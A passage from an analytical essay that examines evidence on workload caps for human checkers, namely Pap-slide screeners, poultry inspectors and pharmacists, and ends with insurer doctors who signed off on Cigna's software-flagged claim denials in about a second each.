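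The fastest of the three screeners accounted for most of the fall in the flagging rate. If all three had kept to their first-stage rates, they would have flagged about 58 more slides in the last stage than the 267 in the individual counts, and 40 of those 58 would have come from the fastest screener. That screener's rate dropped from 11.7 to 8.2 percent when the load rose from 98 to 121 slides a day, then stayed about the same at 128 slides a day. The slowest screener flagged more slides in the middle stage than at her usual pace.

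Slides with atypical cells, the mildest category, fell from 6.7 to 4.9 percent of the total, while the share of these that tested positive for high-risk HPV rose from 47.6 to 58.6 percent. HPV-positive atypical slides therefore fell only from about 3.2 to 2.9 percent of all slides, and other atypical slides fell from about 3.5 to 2.0 percent. Nearly all precancers start with an HPV infection, so most of the atypical slides that the screeners stopped flagging were probably harmless.

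Elsheikh and colleagues interpret the missing atypical slides differently. They think a screener who misses atypical cells is also likely to miss high-grade lesions, which are harder to recognise than low-grade ones. This is plausible, but their data don't show whether it is true. The screeners found 24 high-grade lesions in each of the first and last stages. The percentage fell slightly, but that could be chance.

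The interviews afterwards are better evidence that something had gone wrong. Two of the three had used a timer to keep up their pace. They had stopped glancing outside the fields the software selected, and they passed over subtle changes that would normally have made them read the whole slide. They no longer showed difficult cases to colleagues, because it took too long. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had noticed yeast on the current slide or on one from two slides earlier. All three said they could not work like this routinely, and they felt guilty about thinking less about the patients.

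The researchers had told the screeners that the targets were not quotas, but the screeners treated them as quotas anyway. Screeners may likewise treat the legal maximum as a performance target, despite the federal rule against using it as one.

The study has weaknesses besides its size. No screener kept a steady pace for comparison, and the fast stages always came last, so a shift in the mix of patients or weariness with the project could explain some of the change. The screeners also knew that someone would reread every slide, which may have made them less careful.

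### The same design with another device

Levi and colleagues repeated the experiment with three screeners on the FocalPoint system over six weeks. Elsheikh gives their main results in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*. The table compares them with those from Indianapolis. The last row converts each workload into slide equivalents under the FDA's 2010 count.

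| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Slide equivalents a day | 66 | 83 | 67 | 79 |

The FocalPoint screeners called a third fewer slides abnormal at the faster pace, a larger fall than in Indianapolis. Elsheikh also reports a significant rise in the share of abnormalities missed, but gives it both as a rise from 1 to 6.9 percent and as a 60 percent increase. These figures can't both be right, so the change in sensitivity is unclear.

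Elsheikh argues that the result held at two laboratories with two different devices. That makes the result more convincing, but he co-wrote both studies, his references cite the second only as an abstract, and the two studies together involved six people.

Even the fastest average pace in these studies would be legal today. In the last stage at Indianapolis, the screeners averaged 83 slide equivalents in about 6.7 hours of screening a day, and the prorated federal limit for that time is 84. If their accuracy did suffer, the present cap would not have prevented it.

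### Comparing laboratories with different workloads

Renshaw and Elsheikh took another approach and reviewed the published comparisons of the ThinPrep Imaging System with reading by eye. Elsheikh (2015) summarises what they found, counting every slide as one:

- Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy.
- Between 60 and 103, screeners consistently found more high-grade lesions with the device than by eye.
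- Above 103, they found no more high-grade lesions with the device than by eye.

Like the two experiments, this result suggests that problems begin somewhere above 100 slides a day. But it covers only the device's advantage over the microscope. A laboratory that switched to imaging and read 130 slides a day might lose that advantage and still find as many lesions as before. Laboratories with heavy workloads may also differ in their staff, patients or pay, and a comparison between published studies cannot separate those differences from the effect of pace. Elsheikh's summary does not give the number of screeners involved.

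There is also some evidence about tiredness. Birdsong (2012) told a federal advisory committee that in another study by Elsheikh and colleagues, screeners' performance varied significantly over the working day, and the pattern differed from person to person. Elsheikh's task force presentation makes the stronger claim that most screeners become less accurate after four hours. This raises a doubt about the trials behind the device limits, which included short screening days. The highest average in the ThinPrep trial, 230 slides a day, came from someone who screened for only 4.2 hours a day. In the FocalPoint trial, none of the 12 screeners with reported data averaged more than five hours a day.

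### The 2011 recommendations

A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology used these studies when it drew up its advice on image-assisted screening in 2011. Elsheikh chaired it, and Renshaw, Austin and Moriarty were members. Its three main limits were:

- Nobody should screen Pap tests for more than seven hours in a 24-hour period, and an eight-hour shift should include two paid breaks of 15 minutes and half an hour for lunch.
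- A laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 slide equivalents a day.
- Screeners should read at least 15 percent of imaged slides in full, or twice the percentage found abnormal if that is higher.

The other three recommendations are about measurement. For instance, future studies should use the hours people actually screened, and laboratories should adjust workload figures for how many slides are abnormal.

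If screeners read a fifth of their slides in full, the task force's figure of 70 allows 100 actual slides a day, against about 143 under the federal cap. That is roughly the level above which the studies had found problems. The task force also meant the figure as an average for the laboratory, so a fast screener could exceed it if slower colleagues read less. The three screeners in Indianapolis averaged 66 at their usual pace and said they could easily keep that up.

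The minimum share of full readings limits one way screeners had saved time. It also offsets the incentive the FDA's count creates to avoid full readings. Elsheikh notes that one published study had a full-reading rate as low as 3 percent. But the minimum would not have revealed the problem in Indianapolis, where screeners at their fastest still read 20.1 percent of slides in full, above the 16.6 percent that was twice their abnormal rate. A screener who misses abnormal slides also lowers her abnormal rate, which makes the minimum easier to meet.

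To show why the FDA's limit was too high, Elsheikh calculated how long a screener would have for each slide. At 200 slides in eight hours, she has 144 seconds per slide. By his estimate, handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds, and the computer records take another 43. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides a day, she would have nearly nine seconds per field.

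Few laboratories worked near the faster rate. Elsheikh also reports a survey of 31 laboratories, in which 88 percent of the non-hospital laboratories averaged no more than 120 slides a day and all the hospital laboratories averaged 100 or fewer. Most of the large commercial laboratories, where the pressure was probably greatest, did not take part.

The profession largely accepted the advice. Birdsong (2012), in his *Statement before the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee*, said that the American Society for Clinical Pathology endorsed it. The committee discussed the subject over two days in February, according to CLIAC's *Summary Report* (2012). In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012), a consultant who addressed the committee, said that almost any limit below the current ones would be an improvement but that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient". The legal maximum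 is still 100 slide equivalents.

### Timing 102 cytotechnologists

The FDA's trials had recorded how many slides each person read in a day but not how long any one slide took. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later measured this by timing 102 cytotechnologists on three imaging systems, one of them an updated version of the ThinPrep microscope. Gutierrez presented the results to the same advisory committee in November 2016.

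He reported that the median time for a full reading was close to the 4.8 minutes the law assumes. If regulators used the 75th percentile instead, so that the allowance covered three-quarters of readings rather than half, they might have to lower the limit of 100 slides.

The match with the median only weakly supports the old consensus figure. A few very slow slides can pull the average well above the median, and then 100 slides won't fit into eight hours. The screeners had also worked under the 100-slide limit for years, so they may have learned to pace themselves by it. And the measurements show how long people take over a slide, not how long they need to read it accurately.

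Gutierrez then proposed replacing the fixed weights with individual ones. The imaging system would start each screener on the median times, update her weights from her performance over the previous two to four weeks, and calculate her workload automatically. Regulators could keep the weights within a range, such as the 25th to 75th percentiles of the times in the study. He suggested a pilot programme before wider use.

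This would end the assumption that a slow, careful reader works as fast as everyone else. The automatic count would also spare laboratories arithmetic that many of them get wrong. But a screener who rushes would record shorter times, which would lower her weights and let her read more slides. A minimum weight would limit this, but preventing it would require measuring her accuracy, and two to four weeks is too short for that. The FDA used the fixed weights when it authorised Genius in 2024.

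### Fast and slow readers in the Genius trial

The main evidence against a link between speed and accuracy comes from Hologic's trial of Genius, in which the company timed all 12 cytotechnologists. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case, but differences in speed accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variation in their sensitivity for any abnormality (r² = 0.003). The fastest reader caught 92.3 percent of the abnormal slides, and the slowest caught 98.0 percent but also flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones.

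The data are too limited to support Hologic's conclusion that reading time did not affect diagnostic performance. With 12 readers, the result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.6, which would be strong. Each laboratory also had its own set of slides, so it is fairer to compare only the three readers within each laboratory. At Site 2, sensitivity rose with reading time, from 85.5 percent for the fastest reader to 98.0 percent for the slowest. At Site 1, the slowest reader was the least sensitive, and the other two sites showed no clear pattern.

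The more important problem is that Hologic compared different people. A quick reader may be quick because she is good at the job, so we can't learn much from her speed about what would happen if her manager asked her to go a third faster. In the Indianapolis study, the fastest of the three screeners called the most slides abnormal when they all worked at their usual pace, so speed and thoroughness seemed to go together. But that screener's rate of abnormal calls also fell the most when the pace increased.

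If readers differ mostly in skill, a single cap will hold back some very good readers and protect nobody from the slow, inaccurate ones. Individual limits suit that case better, provided the supervisor can find out who is accurate. A single cap is useful mainly when readers are pressured to exceed their natural pace.

The trial is also a poor test of a heavy day, because about a third of the slides were abnormal and the readers fitted the cases in around other work. Eleven of the 12 median times were below the 144 seconds a case that the cap allows, but the readers kept up that pace for much shorter stretches than a full day. Some cases also took far longer than the median. One reader had a median of 104 seconds but took nearly 11 minutes or longer on one case in twenty.

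In their more realistic sample of routine cases, Murphy and colleagues found that cytotechnologists averaged 64.8 seconds a case with Genius and 133.2 with the ThinPrep Imaging System. The same pairs of readers used both devices, and they did not obviously miss more abnormal cases when they took half the time. But they were faster because the device changed the task, so the result doesn't show that they could safely halve their time again on the same device, or that a number of slides that is safe with one device is safe with another.

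### Whether the law reduced cancer

None of these studies followed patients to see who developed cancer. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988*, written in 1992, used a published simulation of how the disease develops and how screening detects it to predict CLIA's effect on cancer. It estimated that cutting the share of abnormal tests reported as negative from 15 to 5 percent would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women screened, assuming the same women continued to be tested.

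The new rules would also raise the price of a test, and some women would stop getting tested. Under moderate assumptions, the number of cancers prevented fell from 66 to 11 per 100,000. Under less favourable assumptions, the rules led to a large increase in cancer, particularly among uninsured women. The researchers recommended delaying the rules until there were better data on how often laboratories missed disease.

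The simulation covered the law's quality rules as a whole, chiefly proficiency testing, so it does not isolate the slide cap's effect. Its results suggest that, if the benefit is roughly proportional, each percentage-point drop in the miss rate prevents six or seven cancers per 100,000 women. A cap that improved sensitivity by two points would prevent about 13, but a fairly small loss of access to screening could cancel out that benefit. It is uncertain whether the cap raised prices enough to matter, since it affected only laboratories that had been reading slides faster than the law now allowed.

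Comparing cancer rates before and after 1992 would not answer the question either. The same law brought in proficiency tests for screeners and compulsory rescreening, and laboratories soon moved to new methods. By 2015, according to Elsheikh, 85 to 90 percent of American Pap tests used liquid-based samples, and imaging devices were used for more than half of those. HPV testing then began to find women whose slides looked normal. Because a cancer usually takes ten years or more to develop after infection, the effects of all these changes would overlap. Dr Henry, one of the pathologists Paxton interviewed in 2010, considered the recognition that workloads need a cap one of CLIA's major improvements. He added that nobody yet knew how the new way of counting slides affected accuracy.

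Poland's screening records link cancers to the laboratories that read the slides, but they are evidence about a laboratory's size, not its pace. Among women who developed invasive cancer within three years of a Pap test, the odds that the test had come back normal were 1.6 times as high if the laboratory read fewer than 9,000 slides a year, according to *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis*. The researchers tried thresholds from 2,000 to 25,000 in steps of 1,000, and the effect was largest at 9,000, so 1.6 is probably an overestimate.

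A busy laboratory may simply have more screeners, each with a moderate load. Still, the result suggests that people can read too few slides as well as too many. European guidelines recommend that a laboratory read at least 15,000 slides a year to maintain its expertise, although that number, like the American maximum, is based on expert opinion.

### Which claims about the cap hold up

The best-supported claim is that pushing a screener well beyond her usual pace makes her flag fewer slides. Six people on two devices each flagged somewhat fewer slides or belonged to a group that did, and the interviews explain how this happened. Some of the unflagged slides probably showed real disease, but how much is uncertain because the clearest decline in Indianapolis was in borderline slides without high-risk HPV.

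If an increase of about a third causes trouble, it seems safe to infer that the workloads of the 1980s did too. Someone who reads 250 slides by eye in eight hours has less than two minutes for each, and no device to show her where to look. Nobody has tested this directly, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow a test on real patients without a full second reading. But it would be very surprising if a person could search thousands of cells that quickly all day without missing more disease, so the case for some cap is fairly strong.

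The evidence for setting the cap at 100 slides is much weaker. The studies do not compare reading 80 slides by eye with reading 100 or 120, so they cannot show that screeners in New York and California find more disease under those states' lower limits. For imaging devices, the studies suggest that the cap is too high to protect accuracy, but six screeners are a weak basis for choosing another number. The studies also provide no good evidence that the cap has reduced cancer.

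New York's proposal to raise its cap from 80 slides to 100 would be a chance to learn more. A few laboratories there could use the Canadian method, in which a second screener takes a quick first look at the slides, to measure each screener's sensitivity for several months before and after the change.

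## Caps on poultry inspectors and pharmacists

American law also limits how many slaughtered chickens a plant may run past a government inspector each minute. This limit applies to the production line, unlike the Pap slide limit, which applies to each screener across employers. That makes it easy to check, but it doesn't set how many people share the work.

### From four inspectors to one

Federal law requires an inspector to examine the carcass of every bird. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that employs the inspectors, sets the maximum line speeds. In its February 2026 proposal to raise them, *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments*, the agency explains that each maximum reflects how long an inspector needs to examine a carcass effectively.

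Under the older Streamlined Inspection System, each inspector may inspect at most 35 young chickens a minute. Inspectors stand along the line, look for diseased or damaged carcasses, and tell plant employees which defects to trim. With four inspectors, a line can run at 140 birds a minute, the fastest speed any of the older systems allows for young chickens.

FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) added the optional New Poultry Inspection System. In plants that choose it, company employees first sort the carcasses and remove the unacceptable ones. One government inspector then looks at the washed and trimmed birds just before the chiller. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Maximum line speed rates under the New Poultry Inspection System*, limits these lines to 140 young chickens or 55 turkeys a minute.

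The table converts the limits into the average time an inspector has per bird, which is 60 seconds divided by the number of birds per minute per inspector.

| System | Birds a minute on the line | Inspectors on the line | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, chickens | 140 | 4 | 1.71 |
| New system, chickens | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
| New system, chickens, with a waiver or under the 2026 proposal | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |
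| New system, turkeys | 55 | 1 | 1.09 |
| New system, turkeys, under the 2026 proposal | 60 | 1 | 1.00 |

When a chicken line switched from four inspectors to one, the maximum load per inspector quadrupled. The line's speed alone would not show this increase, because the line could keep running at 140 birds a minute.

The agency's justification is that the inspector's task is easier now because the sorters have already removed most of the bad birds. Regulators used similar reasoning when they let cytotechnologists count a slide as half if software had selected the areas to examine. The argument has some merit, but the sorters, who work for the plant, now do the searching, and the line-speed rule doesn't limit how many birds each of them checks. The inspector sees a long run of carcasses that are nearly all acceptable, which probably makes it harder to stay alert for the few that aren't.

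### Waivers

The speed of 175 birds a minute comes from a pilot project that FSIS began in 1997 at 20 chicken, five turkey and five hog plants. Company employees did the sorting, and the agency concluded that its inspectors could still examine every carcass effectively at up to 175 birds a minute, so it proposed that speed as the limit for the new system. After public comments it settled on 140 because it wanted to see whether other plants could keep contamination under control, but it gave the 20 pilot chicken plants waivers to continue at the higher speed.

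In September 2017 the National Chicken Council, an industry group, petitioned for waivers that would let plants run as fast as they could while keeping their process under control. FSIS denied the petition in January 2018 but said in the same letter that it would consider requests from other plants to run at up to 175 birds per minute.

To qualify for a waiver, a plant needed a year's experience of the new system, a clean recent compliance record, and a place in one of the two better categories for *Salmonella* contamination. It also had to show that its equipment or procedures would maintain or improve food safety at the higher speed. Food Safety News' *Poultry line speed waivers possible if new criteria is met* (2018) described the policy as keeping the limit while offering waivers from it.

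Plants with waivers had to run at least one line routinely above 140 birds per minute, because FSIS wanted data on fast lines. The regulation allows waivers only for limited periods and for experimentation. But by 2024, ten years after the first waivers under the new system, 44 plants had them and were producing 33 percent of the country's young chickens.

The agency stopped accepting requests in March 2020, saying that it would soon have enough data to decide on a new rule.

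### Contamination at higher speeds

FSIS bases its claim that faster lines are safe for consumers on a peer-reviewed 2021 study that it commissioned. The study covered all 97 chicken plants that operated under the new system between July 2018 and July 2019. Neither *Salmonella* on carcasses nor official records of food safety violations were significantly more common at plants with waivers.

This is useful evidence that a well-run plant can work faster without becoming noticeably dirtier. But plants needed good *Salmonella* results to get a waiver, while the comparison group included plants that might not have qualified. If the faster plants were already cleaner, similar results could hide some harm from running faster, unless the statistical models fully corrected for the difference. Several of the plants with waivers also ran at only 140 to 160 birds a minute, so the study is weaker evidence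 about 175 birds a minute than its sample size suggests.

The study also doesn't show whether inspectors are missing birds with visible disease, which is what matters for a limit on inspectors. *Salmonella* can't be seen on a carcass, so testing for it doesn't measure how well inspectors spot visible disease. Violation records are not much better, because inspectors write them and won't record a problem they overlook.

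In a more direct check, an FSIS inspector takes ten birds off the line and looks for visible faeces, signs of blood poisoning and defects that the plant should have trimmed. At 175 birds a minute, ten birds pass in 3.4 seconds. The check resembles the ten percent rescreen in cytology but samples a much smaller share of the total. It could reveal a plant whose process has broken down, but estimating how often an inspector misses a rare defect would take a great many checks. To measure the inspector's sensitivity directly, FSIS could hang carcasses with known defects among the others and count how many the inspector catches.

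The industry also cites a national trend. *Salmonella* illnesses per million pounds of chicken eaten have fallen by 9.2 percent since 2017, according to the National Chicken Council's *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026). This is weak evidence about the effect of line speed, because two-thirds of the chicken comes from plants without waivers and many other things affect illness rates.

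### The workers on the same line

The speed limit exists to give inspectors enough time, but it also affects the plant employees who hang and cut the birds. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026) quotes Debbie Berkowitz, a former chief of staff at OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. She said that machines have meaningfully taken over only evisceration, the removal of the organs, and that workers still make tens of thousands of cuts a shift by hand.

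The two sides cite injury figures that measure different things. Food Safety News reported that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had found carpal tunnel syndrome in 34 to 42 percent of poultry workers and signs of nerve damage in the hands and wrists of 76 percent. The National Chicken Council points to a 2024 rate of 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, below the 3.3 for all food manufacturing.

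The industry's figure includes only cases that someone reported and recorded. A workers' rights group in Atlanta told the Journal-Constitution that calls about safety violations had fallen drastically since early 2025, which it attributed to fear of immigration enforcement. This is one group's impression, and it concerns a period after the 2024 injury figures, but it is a good reason not to treat few complaints as proof of safety.

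In July 2020 the United Food and Commercial Workers union sued FSIS for granting waivers without considering the plants' workers. The agency responded in 2022 by requiring plants with waivers to submit monthly safety data and take part in a study by outside researchers, known as PULSE. FSIS published the study in January 2025.

The researchers found that 40 percent of workers had work-related pain, but that workers in faster plants did not report it more often. The risk of musculoskeletal disorders depended more on the piece rate, the number of chicken parts each worker handled per minute. Piece rates were similar in fast and slow plants because the faster ones put more people on a job or ran individual work stations more slowly.

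If four people share a cutting job on a line that runs at 140 birds a minute, each handles 35 birds a minute. If the plant speeds the line up to 175 and adds a fifth worker, each still handles 35. If it adds nobody, each handles nearly 44. A limit on line speed treats both cases the same, although each worker has to work a quarter faster in the second.

FSIS concludes from the study that limiting line speed is not an effective way to prevent injuries. The researchers objected that the proposal "fundamentally misunderstands and mischaracterizes the scope and results" of their work, according to Grist's *Trump’s plan for ultra-fast meat processing would be a disaster for workers*.

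The agency is probably right that line speed alone is a poor guide to a worker's pace, but that doesn't mean raising the limit is harmless. The plants in the study kept piece rates down through staffing, and those with waivers knew researchers were watching and had to submit safety data every month. FSIS ended that reporting requirement in March 2025. It lists extra labour among the possible costs of faster lines, but its proposal would not require plants to hire anyone.

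The current limit doesn't seem to protect workers well either. The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* reports that 81 percent of the poultry workers researchers evaluated were at high risk of musculoskeletal disorders. A maximum piece rate would more directly address the danger that PULSE identified. FSIS says it has no legal power to impose one and instead encourages plants to review their staffing. OSHA has the power but turned down a petition about work speeds in 2015, partly because it lacked resources.

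### The 2026 proposal

The proposal FSIS published on 19 February 2026 would let every chicken plant under the new system run at 175 birds a minute without a waiver, and raise the turkey limit from 55 to 60. The evidence on turkeys is limited because, as the agency acknowledges, only one plant still has a waiver to run at 60.

The proposal would also specify where on the line the speed limit applies. The current regulation does not, although officials have usually checked the speed at the point of inspection. FSIS would base the maximum speed on the time an inspector needs to examine a carcass. The limit's explicit purpose would then be to protect the inspector's work, and any benefit to workers who cut up birds elsewhere in the plant would be incidental.

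The agency would no longer require plants to attest each year that they monitor working conditions. It argues that Congress gave it authority over food safety only, and that a 2025 Supreme Court decision on environmental reviews frees it from analysing effects it can't regulate. The argument matters because in 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored a speed limit for hogs after finding that FSIS had ignored comments about worker safety. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) describes a parallel proposal to abolish that limit of 1,106 hogs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds.

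FSIS estimates that if 58 more chicken plants used the change to speed up their lines by about 15 percent, the net benefit would be $184 million a year. Those 58 plants produce 39 percent of the country's young chickens. Counting the plants that already have waivers, about 72 percent of production would then come from plants running lines faster than 140 birds a minute.

Consumer groups oppose the change, including the Safe Food Coalition members who signed its *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026). The food workers' union estimated that more than 22,000 comments were against the poultry proposal, Grist reported. The comment period closed on 20 April. In July, the National Chicken Council reported in *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) that FSIS was working toward a final rule. The federal agenda it summarises lists what agencies hope to do, and its dates are not commitments,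 according to Mondaq's *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions*. Until FSIS issues a final rule, a plant without a waiver is limited to 140 birds per minute.

### Prescriptions per pharmacist

Pharmacists also do a kind of inspection. Before a patient receives a medicine, the pharmacist checks that the drug and dose match the prescription and that the drug will not interact dangerously with the patient's other drugs. A pharmacist in a hurry could miss a mismatch or a dangerous interaction.

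In Japan, a long-standing ministerial ordinance requires a pharmacy to have at least one pharmacist for every 40 prescriptions it handles on an average day. Prescriptions from eye doctors, dentists, and ear, nose and throat specialists each count as two-thirds of a prescription, presumably because they tend to be simpler. A pharmacy that averages 90 ordinary prescriptions and 45 from eye doctors has a weighted total of 90 + 30 = 120, so it needs three pharmacists.

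If each pharmacist works eight hours, the standard allows an average of 12 minutes per prescription. But the pharmacy calculates its daily average from the previous year's total, so the formula doesn't prevent one pharmacist from dispensing 60 prescriptions on a busy Monday. The Japanese rule is therefore closer to a staffing ratio than to a throughput cap. It applies to the pharmacy, which reports its yearly total to the prefecture, so an individual pharmacist doesn't break it by working too fast.

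In 2022 the Japanese government's regulatory reform council called for a review of this cap, arguing that machines could now do much of the counting and packing. Pharmacists' representatives objected that the time saved should go to advising patients. Their argument has some force, because packing tablets faster doesn't shorten the check for dangerous combinations.

The United States has no federal limit on prescriptions per pharmacist. North Carolina's pharmacy board prohibits pharmacists from dispensing at an hourly or daily rate that endangers the public, and prohibits pharmacies from allowing it. The rule sets no number, so the board can consider how complicated the prescriptions were and how much help the pharmacist had. But a pharmacist can't know in advance exactly where the limit lies, and the board will probably examine the pace only after something has gone wrong.

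Since 2022, California has instead banned chain pharmacies from setting quotas, which measure pharmacists or technicians against a fixed number of tasks, such as prescriptions filled or vaccinations given. A manager cannot demand 200 prescriptions a day, but a pharmacist may still fill 200 if that many customers come in and nobody else is on duty. The slide limit has the opposite weakness, since it caps a screener at 100 slides but lets her employer pay by the slide unless a state such as Maryland forbids it.

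Some evidence suggests that a heavier load causes pharmacists to miss more. In a 2007 study of American pharmacies, Malone and colleagues found that each additional prescription per pharmacist-hour was associated with about a 3 percent higher risk of dispensing a potentially harmful combination of drugs. Busy pharmacies may differ from quiet ones in their patients, software and staff, so pace may not explain all of the increase. The study also doesn't identify a point at which the risk jumps, which would be the natural place for a cap, so it gives no particular support to a limit of 40 a day.

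### Capping a person and capping a line

The table compares the numerical limits.

| Limit | Unit counted | Who or what it binds | Who keeps the count | Response to pressure for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pap slides, United States | Slide equivalents per person per day | The screener, across all employers | The screener and her laboratories | The FDA counted slides as half when software selected the areas to examine |
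| Chickens, United States | Birds per minute | The production line | The plant, with checks by government inspectors | FSIS granted waivers, then proposed a higher limit |
| Prescriptions, Japan | Average daily prescriptions per pharmacist | The pharmacy | The pharmacy, which reports to the prefecture | A government council called for a review |

EU rules for airport security limit how long screeners view X-ray images of baggage, rather than how many items they screen. A screener should not normally view an uninterrupted flow of images for more than 20 minutes, and must then stop viewing them for at least ten minutes.

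The poultry limit is the easiest of these to enforce. Federal inspectors work in every plant under the new system, and anyone with a stopwatch can check the line speed. The check doesn't depend on honest reports of hours or second jobs. In cytology, an inspector may arrive two years after the screening and have to rely on the screener's own records.

But the person watching a line can't control its pace. A cytotechnologist can spend half an hour on a difficult slide and make up the time on easy ones, while a poultry inspector has 0.43 seconds for each carcass, whether it is doubtful or obviously healthy. The regulation partly compensates by letting the inspector in charge slow the line. FindLaw's *Maximum line speed rates under the New Poultry Inspection System* gives the grounds, which include how the birds are presented, the health of the flock and signs that the plant is losing control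 of its process.

Cytology has no close equivalent to this power. A technical supervisor can lower a screener's limit because of her record, but the regulation doesn't provide for a lower limit on a day when the slides are unusually hard. The supervisor also works for the laboratory that profits from the slides, whereas the poultry inspector works for the government. Inspectors may not use the power often enough, however, particularly as the department has fewer staff to inspect plants than it used to, according to The New Lede.

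Under the February proposal, FSIS would drop the conditions that plants had to meet for a waiver, relying heavily on inspectors' power to slow any line that got into trouble. FSIS also asked for comments on allowing more than 175 birds per minute, or on having no fixed maximum at all, as in every EU country except the Netherlands. At present, a plant breaks the rule as soon as it exceeds the maximum. Without a maximum, an inspector would have to judge that a particular line was too fast and defend that judgement to a company that loses money whenever the line slows down.

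## Rules on human review of automated decisions

The instructions for the Genius system limit a screener to 200 cases a day, so at least one American rule already caps how much AI-selected material a person may check. California's insurance law and the EU's AI Act require a competent person to take part in certain decisions, but let the organisation choose how many of them that person handles. People can therefore dispute what counts as taking part, and a federal court in California is now considering whether a doctor who spends about a second on an insurance claim has reviewed it.

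### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a test or treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. In 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

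Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test with the code for the patient's diagnosis and approves the payment if the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that test. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to rule on claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

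The 1.2-second average comes from internal documents, but another figure in the report makes it credible. A company spreadsheet lists 121,000 denials by one medical director in January and February 2022. If that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received an average of 9.5 seconds. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so the main allegation holds even if the true average was several times higher. This assumes that the spreadsheet counts denials, which former Cigna doctors confirmed. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

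Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a longer reply, it said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94 percent of the claims checked this way. Patients had already received treatment, and their doctors could resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that the other claims went to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

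The 94 percent figure doesn't refute the criticism, because the software approved those claims without a doctor. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 percent, PxDx handled about five million claims in the two months, and the doctors dealt only with those that could be denied. The limit of 50 claims applies to each batch, not each day, so the doctor with 121,000 denials would have needed about 60 batches a day. At 1.2 seconds a claim, each batch would have taken one minute. In its reply, Cigna gave no other figure for the time its doctors spent.

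Cigna's argument that the check is simple is stronger. If payment depends only on whether a code is on a published list, a doctor can quickly confirm that the code is missing. But software can do that without a doctor. A doctor adds something only by noticing that a particular patient needed the test anyway, which requires looking at the patient's record.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one such patient. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often PxDx was wrong, but it does show that reading a patient's record could reveal that a refused test was justified.

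### Why the reviews were so short

Before PxDx, a nurse typically screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna therefore often just paid for cheap tests. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

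In a 2014 presentation on whether to add a nerve test to its PxDx list, Cigna estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Those savings depended on people spending almost no time on the claims. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would have lost money on the added denials.

A cytology laboratory that has to slow its screeners down needs more of them, because every slide still has to be read. But if an insurer's doctors have to slow down, it can approve the cheap claims without having a doctor review them, as Cigna did before PxDx. Longer reviews would probably have cost Cigna more in claim payments than in doctors' salaries.

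Patients also find out when a claim is denied, whereas a woman with a missed lesion is told her result is normal, so appeals should in principle expose bad reviews quickly. But Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that the chair of a House committee had written to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals. That rate is hard to interpret because patients with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

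Cigna also timed its doctors on harder decisions. Its dashboards from early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, a decision made before an expensive treatment about whether to cover it. Most drug requests were supposed to take two to five minutes. These figures come from a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

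Cigna expected its medical directors to spend four minutes on a case, or 15 cases an hour, which is close to the maximum of 12.5 slides an hour that CLIA allows a cytotechnologist. The medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes. The expected pace gave them a reason to hurry even when a case was difficult, and they had no legal maximum to cite if they refused.

### The lawsuits

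Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. *Cigna faces second class-action suit over automated claims denials* (Shryock, 2023) reported a similar suit in Connecticut the following month.

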